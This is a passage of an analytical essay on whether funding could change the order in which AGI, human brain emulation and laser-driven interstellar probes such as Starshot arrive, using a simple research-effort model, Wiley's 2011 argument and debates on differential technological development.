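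Satellite companies and governments already pay for cheaper launches. Cheaper launches would help a crewed ship, which would have to be assembled in space. At about $1,500 per kilogram, one of the lowest prices of the mid-2020s, lifting Millis's 25,000-tonne ship without its fuel would cost nearly $40 billion. Lower prices would do little for Starshot, which needs to launch only a mother ship. They can also make advanced engines less attractive, as happened with DRACO.

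Lasers have a large market in communications and manufacturing, and Benford hopes that demand from makers of self-driving cars will lower prices. But those customers buy small lasers that work separately. None needs 100 million lasers with their light waves in step, so even if the price fell to a cent per watt, Starshot would probably have to pay for synchronizing them.

Armed forces want more powerful lasers and better ways to aim them through the atmosphere. In the 1980s the American military secretly developed a way to correct for turbulence by using a laser to create an artificial star, and astronomers now use this method in large telescopes. But a laser weapon needs only enough power to destroy its target. Israel's Iron Beam, which shoots down rockets and drones, produces about 100 kilowatts, and Starshot's laser would be a million times as powerful. Other countries would have good reason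 to see such a laser as a weapon, so building it without an international agreement could be politically impossible.

Benford's most promising suggestion is to build the laser in stages and use the partial versions to send power to satellites, remove debris from orbit or push sails quickly to Mars and the outer planets. The project would then have something to sell before it was finished, as AI companies do. *Scientists Say They've Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists at the European Space Agency have suggested using lasers to adjust the positions of satellites. But nobody has shown that customers would pay enough for these services to finance a laser of this size.

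Meanwhile, universities continue the work on a small scale. Students at Cornell have published results from two lightsail experiments (Williams, 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*). *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a new ultrathin sail material, though nobody has yet built a craft that could make the trip.

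Astronomers are the most likely customers for the probe itself. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, the same as Benford's target cost for Starshot, so governments sometimes pay that much for one scientific instrument. But thousands of astronomers can use the telescope to study many objects, and it began returning results within months of launch. Starshot would send back 100 kilobytes about one star system, starting more than 24 years after launch, and funders usually value results less when they are that far in the future.

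Governments might see much more to gain from an interstellar probe if a telescope found signs of life on a planet close enough to reach. *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach* (McInnes, 2026) describes astronomers' excitement after the recent confirmation of an atmosphere around LHS 1140b, a rocky planet 48 light-years away where water might be liquid. That planet is too far for Starshot, which would take about 240 years to get there, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, has a planet about the size of Earth.

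## Whether funding could change the order of arrival

### Wiley's argument

In 2011 DARPA announced the 100 Year Starship project, which was meant to produce a workable plan for an interstellar mission within a century. The computer scientist Keith Wiley replied in *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel* (2011) that the crew would probably not be human. He argued that AGI and mind uploading would both arrive before anyone could send people to the stars, so a ship could carry computers and there would be little point in sending bodies.

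Wiley imagined rerunning history many times. The bow and arrow would come before the aeroplane in practically every run, and he found it hard to think of any two existing technologies that would be equally likely to arrive in either order. He therefore thought future technologies must have a likely order as well.

He suggested that three things decide the order in which technologies arrive. Some technologies are prerequisites for others, as the wheel is for the wagon. Some need a larger and better organised society. One person can build a dinghy, but an ocean-going ship takes a big workforce and a mature economy. And some are harder to build. For example, a steam engine is harder to build than a printing press made mostly of wood.

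The thought experiment works best for technologies centuries apart. The laser and the contraceptive pill both arrived in 1960, but they drew on different sciences and had different funders, so neither seems to have had to come first. AGI, uploading and starflight also have largely separate origins, so if any two of them are close together in time, their order could depend on who funds them.

Neither prerequisites nor difficulty clearly puts starflight last. Wiley himself doubted that it requires AGI or uploading, and he thought the most basic interstellar engines might be simpler than AGI, since they are barely more complicated than ordinary rockets. With such engines, however, the journey takes tens of thousands of years. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Engineers could have aimed a similar probe at a star in the 1970s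 if they had accepted such a long journey.

So most of the argument depends on the size and organisation of society, which largely means money. Wiley pointed out that AGI and uploading advance as by-products of ordinary computing and brain research, while work in other fields doesn't advance starflight as easily. Later events support him, since gamers paid for the chips that AI needed, and AI then helped neuroscientists trace neurons. But the order then depends on what people want to buy, and a society that wanted different things might develop these technologies in a different order.

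Wiley also judged how far off each technology was by how much research was under way. Scientists regularly reported progress in AI and were willing to guess dates for AGI and uploading, while no expert expected anyone to start building a starship in a comparable time. He concluded that starflight was several decades behind, possibly a century.

A large amount of research on a goal shows that people care about it and can find something to work on, but the goal may still be far away. Fusion has had large research programmes since the 1950s, but there is still no fusion power plant. Wiley listed Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project among the relevant research, but neither produced a realistic simulation of a human brain. He expected suspended animation, which would let a human crew sleep through the trip, to arrive well before AGI, because the first clinical trials had just won approval. Fifteen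 years later, surgeons have tried cooling badly injured patients to gain an hour or two, but nobody can suspend a person for years. AI did advance quickly, but mainly through neural networks, which his essay doesn't mention.

Wiley's forecast about human crews still looks strong because the gap between AI and crewed starships is so wide. AI systems already do a good deal of intellectual work, while Millis's central estimate for a ship carrying 500 people to no particular destination was about 2200. A summary on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, noted that Wiley assumed no disruptive breakthrough in propulsion, but even a breakthrough would leave a lot to build.

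Whether uploading or a small uncrewed probe will come first is much less certain. The probe needs a far cheaper laser, and uploading needs a way to find out how synapses change. Either problem could delay its technology by decades. If funding can change the order in which any of these technologies arrive, it can probably do so for these two.

### How money moves a date

A simple model shows roughly how much difference funding could make. Suppose a technology needs a total research effort E, and each year's spending, s, contributes s^λ towards it. If λ is 1, doubling spending doubles the year's progress. If λ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the last, perhaps because research teams duplicate one another's work or the best people already work in the field.

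If spending stays flat, the wait is

T = E / s^λ

and multiplying the budget by k cuts it to

T / k^λ

For example, if the wait is 50 years and λ is 0.5, ten times the money cuts it to 50/√10, or about 16 years.

The result is different if the budget was going to grow anyway. When spending starts at s and grows continuously at a rate g, the field reaches the required effort after T years if

E = s^λ × (e^(λgT) − 1) / (λg)

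E is the same whatever the budget, so with k times the money at every date the new wait is

T′ = ln(1 + (e^(λgT) − 1) / k^λ) / (λg)

With growth of 10 percent a year, ten times the money cuts the 50-year wait to about 30 years instead of 16. Over a very long wait, the saving approaches

ln(k) / g

or 23 years in this example. A field growing at 10 percent a year would have had ten times the budget in 23 years without any help. The extra money gives it that budget now, but the field has to manage without the research it would have done in those 23 years, so it saves only about 20.

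| λ | New wait, flat spending | New wait, spending growing at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 28 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 28 years | 35 years |

The table again assumes an original wait of 50 years and ten times the funding. Diminishing returns make a big difference in a stagnant field but a much smaller one in a field that is already growing.

We can use the same equations to estimate how long reduced funding would delay a technology. Suppose AGI is five years away, λ is 0.5 and spending doubles every year. If funders cut spending to a tenth and it then resumed doubling, AGI would be about eight years away. If they instead held spending at its current level, AGI would be more than 13 years away. So even a one-time 90% cut would delay AGI less than a lasting freeze.

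Making one technology arrive before another can be very expensive. If a technology is 50 years away at a constant level of spending, bringing it to ten years away would take 25 times as much spending per year if λ is 0.5, and 625 times as much if λ is 0.25.

All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure λ or E for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In the model, more research always brings the goal closer, but fusion and cancer researchers had to wait for discoveries that nobody knew how to produce on demand. Progress in another field can also cut E suddenly, as cheap graphics chips did for neural networks.

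### Steps that money cannot shorten

Some steps take the same time whatever anyone spends. If F years of the original wait are fixed and spending is flat, k times the money reduces the wait to

F + (T − F) / k^λ

If funding cannot shorten ten of the 50 years, ten times the money reduces the wait to about 23 years instead of 16, and no budget could reduce it below ten.

A 2026 memo on AI safety strategy, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates how long these steps would take for a human emulation. It assumes that AGI has already arrived and can design experiments and analyse brain scans with almost no delay, so the remaining work is mostly physical.

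| Step | Time after AGI |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

Researchers would have to do most of this in sequence, because they can't test a mouse emulation without knowing the rules for its neurons, and wouldn't want to destroy a human brain before the method works in mice. The figures add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives a very optimistic total of about six months and says the work could easily take more than a year.

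Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them in these experiments, and the chemical preparation of a brain takes several weeks. Money helps more with scanning, because laboratories can work on many pieces of the brain at once. They would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish in a year and about four times as many to finish in three months. Manufacturers make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, but the design is fairly simple and they could expand production.

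Training people also takes time. The memo's author thinks a field of fewer than 500 people couldn't absorb a billion dollars quickly, and expects such a sum to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Myers's work on biomedical grants is consistent with this view, since scientists demanded a lot of money to change topics even modestly.

For a probe like Starshot's, the fixed time is mostly the 25 years between launch and the first signal from the star. Even if the laser were ready today, that signal would not reach us until the early 2050s. If "arrival" means the first launch, these 25 years don't count, and starflight has a much better chance of coming before uploading.

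### How the three technologies affect one another

In the model so far, each technology develops independently, but AGI could speed up the other two. Suppose emulation is 30 years away, and AGI arrives in five years and makes brain research ten times faster. The remaining 25 years of research would then take 2.5 years, so emulation would arrive 7.5 years from now.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, with emulation a year or more later. Schons is more doubtful about the speed-up from AI. In a passage the memo quotes, he predicts that AI will help enormously with some parts of the work, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Both forecasts put emulation after AGI on present budgets, but they differ over whether it would come soon after.

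If AGI does speed up brain research this much, money spent on emulation now may mostly pay for work that AI could later do in weeks. The memo's rough guess is that all the field's work before AGI would shorten the later project by about half a month if AGI is three years away, and by about three months if it is 20 years away.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, mainly argues that brain research could also help AI before it helps uploading. Its author would welcome a finished emulation but expects researchers to get stuck partway. Someone who learned to copy how a small piece of human cortex learns would still be far from copying a person, but an AI company might already find the method valuable. The author thinks this holds for almost any project that has solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problem.

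A team short of data would also be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the model until it performs well. The author objects that it's much easier to find something that works than to find what the human brain does. The team could end up with a capable AI system that is less human than the brain it started from.

Investors are already paying for this kind of research. Flourish, a company that hopes to build AI inspired by the brain, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That sum is several times the combined annual salaries of everyone working on emulation. Flourish wants to build models that use much less electricity, since by its own figures a graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information.

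The historical record gives less reason to fear that neuroscience will speed up AI. AI developers have borrowed little from it in recent years, and even MICrONS mostly helped neuroscientists. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The essay attributes the lack of crossover to neuroscientists not having got very far yet. If so, a successful programme could speed up AI even if a small one does not. But AI has advanced so quickly without help from brain research that even a successful programme might now come too late to add much.

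AI's effect on starflight depends on the size of the craft. A message to Alpha Centauri and back takes more than eight years, so a craft there would have to make its own decisions. According to the memo, one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 high-end chips. Servers with that many chips weigh roughly 130 to 260 kilograms, which a large ship could easily carry but a one-gram probe could not.

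An uploaded crew would be much heavier with today's equipment. At 20,000 chips per person, the servers for one upload would weigh about 325 tonnes and draw about 25 megawatts, so the small, powerful computers Wiley imagined would require far better hardware than we have. But the crew could travel switched off, as stored data. The memo estimates 3 to 5 petabytes per brain, which would fit on about 40 of the largest solid-state drives, weighing less than ten kilograms in total. Wiley imagined machines building robot bodies from raw materials at the destination, and they would have to build the computers too.

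He also thought uploads would remove the last good reason to send people. Astronauts followed probes to the Moon partly because they had better judgement than the machines of the time, and partly because people wanted to go themselves. AI would remove the first reason. An upload could satisfy the wish to go, but only for someone who believes the upload would be them.

### Changing the order on purpose

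Some people want technologies to arrive in a safer order. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) reprints and comments on in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. For example, they could develop vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

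Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, since a ban can be worth having even if some determined people get around it. Opposition to nuclear power made some reactor designs so expensive to pursue that companies barely explored them, which suggests that commercial potential partly depends on public opinion and law. Governments can also slow a technology by restricting access to equipment that few companies can make. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and in 2018 the United States began pressing it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

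It is also hard to know which technologies to favour. A shield against nuclear missiles could make a country more willing to attack first, even though it looks defensive. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call it a safety measure. A government that followed Bostrom's advice for 20 years might have sped up the technology that many of the same people later feared most.

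The case for developing emulation before AGI is that we would know more about the kind of mind we were creating. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares an emulation of a particular person with AI that programmers design from scratch and AI that borrows general principles from the brain. He considers the brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three, because it would be as messy as a brain without necessarily having a person's compassion. An emulation would start with human values, and psychologists already know something about identifying dangerous people.

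Bostrom objected that emulation would only postpone the problem. AI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity would face one risky change when emulations arrived and another when that AI did. Eth replied that the second change would be safer if emulated researchers managed it, because they could think much faster than living people and so have more time to solve the problems. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster than people.

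The 2026 memo's figures weaken this reply considerably. It estimates that an emulation on present hardware could run at up to about five times human speed, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars an hour. For that money, an employer could hire a large team of living experts. The memo also raises the concern that small errors in the rules for learning could change someone's personality as a drug would, so the emulated researcher might not be someone we should trust. Faster chips could make emulation faster and cheaper, but they wouldn't fix errors in the copy.

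Eth knew that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first, so he wanted to fund tiny probes that could record what happens inside living synapses. He thought emulation couldn't work without these probes but brain-inspired AI probably could. He also preferred speeding up safeguards to slowing down dangerous research. Few people work on safeguards, so each extra person makes more difference, and the most careful researchers are the most likely to obey a call to stop.

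This is a sensible way to choose between two technologies expected at about the same time. If brain-inspired AI were due in 2050 and emulation in 2053, better probes might well reverse the order. But in 2017, estimates for AGI were spread across the whole century. If ordinary AI reaches AGI in the early 2030s, bringing emulation forward by five years would not change which comes first.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, has thought it very unlikely that emulation would come first, even with targeted funding. His main reason is that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also use its learning method to build AI directly, and someone probably would. He is a little more hopeful in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. He could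 imagine emulation coming first by at least a year if much better methods for mapping human brains became available soon.

He doesn't think copying without understanding would get around this. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he calls it "totally impractical" and compares it to simulating every transistor in a chip. At that level of detail, he says, even the fastest computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed.

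This may be too pessimistic about computing power. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion simple neurons ran at about 1/120 of real time, and better software and more chips could close much of that gap. But the connections in the simulation were estimates, so it isn't evidence against his point about understanding.

Byrnes still wants more money for brain mapping, but for a different purpose. He thinks a few thousand small groups of neurons produce our basic drives, including compassion, and that researchers carefully describe only about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Maps could show which ones to study first, and might help people design AI with kinder motives without revealing much about how the cortex learns. This is differential technological development within neuroscience, and it doesn't depend on emulation arriving first.

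Emulation would have a better chance if governments stopped AI development for long enough. The memo considers this case and finds that extra funding still matters little. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and extra money brings it forward by Δ months. The money changes the order only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months, which has a probability of roughly

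h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This probability is highest when h is 1/T, and it then equals Δ / (2.718 × T). The memo's author guesses that $100 million would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project, which gives a probability of less than 1 percent at best. The length of the pause would matter far more than the extra money. The author estimates a chance of about 1 percent that emulations are useful and governments agree to such a pause.

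### Three ways to spend the money

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest roughly $500 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. We can compare what happens if this spending continues with what might happen if someone spent a similar sum every year on emulation or starflight.

| Where the money goes | Likely order | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Present priorities | AGI, uploading, uncrewed probe, crewed ship | AGI does little to speed up brain research |
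| AI-scale money for emulation | The same, but uploading comes sooner | A long halt to AI development |
| AI-scale money for starflight | AGI, then uploading and the uncrewed probe in either order, then a crewed ship | Laser prices stay high, or AGI makes uploading quick |

Under present priorities, AGI is very likely to come first, and some people would say it already has. Uploading would probably follow, but its date depends on how much AI can speed up laboratory work, on which the memo and Schons disagree. The probe would have to wait for demand from other customers to make lasers cheaper. If those customers appear and brain researchers get stuck on how synapses change, the probe could launch before uploading arrives, without any change in policy.

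Funding brain emulation at the scale of AI would take more than 5,000 times what the field now spends. With flat spending and λ at 0.5, the model cuts a 50-year wait to less than nine months, which is not credible. At this scale, the limits on progress are trained people, fixed steps and missing knowledge. In the memo, the estimated cost is about $100 million for a million measurements of how neurons change and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. An AI-scale budget could cover either, as well as a human brain scan, but the measurements might still miss something essential.

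Some researchers think such a programme could work fairly soon. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg and others discuss a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad), who thought it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. That would be about a decade earlier than Schons's central estimate, but still too late to arrive before AGI if the memo's author is right to expect AGI in five to ten years. The memo's author agrees that money on this scale would bring emulation much closer, but doubts that anyone will spend it before AGI arrives.

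The source of the money would also matter. If funders took it from AI research and kept AI's budget flat for years, they could delay AGI while speeding up emulation. If the money were new, AI research would keep growing and might use some of the results of emulation research. A large emulation programme would probably also train thousands of people whom AI companies would be eager to hire.

**Spending as much on starflight as on AI** could pay for Starshot's laser in 20 years, even at today's price of about $10 trillion. Buying on that scale would probably lower the price, and at $1 per watt the laser would cost only about ten weeks of the budget. Engineers would still have to make the sail, synchronize 100 million lasers and get a signal back. If this work took until the late 2040s, a probe could launch around when Schons expects the first human emulation, and perhaps before anyone uploads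 a particular person, which he thinks will take longer.

AGI could undo that advantage. It could help design the laser and the sail, but people or robots would still have to build an enormous installation, whereas emulation, according to the memo, would need only about a year of laboratory work. Funding the probe is therefore most likely to make it come first if AI is slow to improve brain research. If arrival means reaching the star, researchers have another 21 years to achieve uploading first.

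Even this much money would not put a crewed ship ahead of AGI. The energy to accelerate a 100-tonne ship to a fifth of the speed of light would cost about ten years of the budget, not counting the energy to stop. The budget could easily cover a ship ten times slower, but its journey would last more than 200 years, and fully testing whether a sealed habitat can keep people alive for two centuries would take at least that long. Engineers would have to launch without knowing whether the habitat would work, and the passengers would need a reason to go when a machine could go instead.
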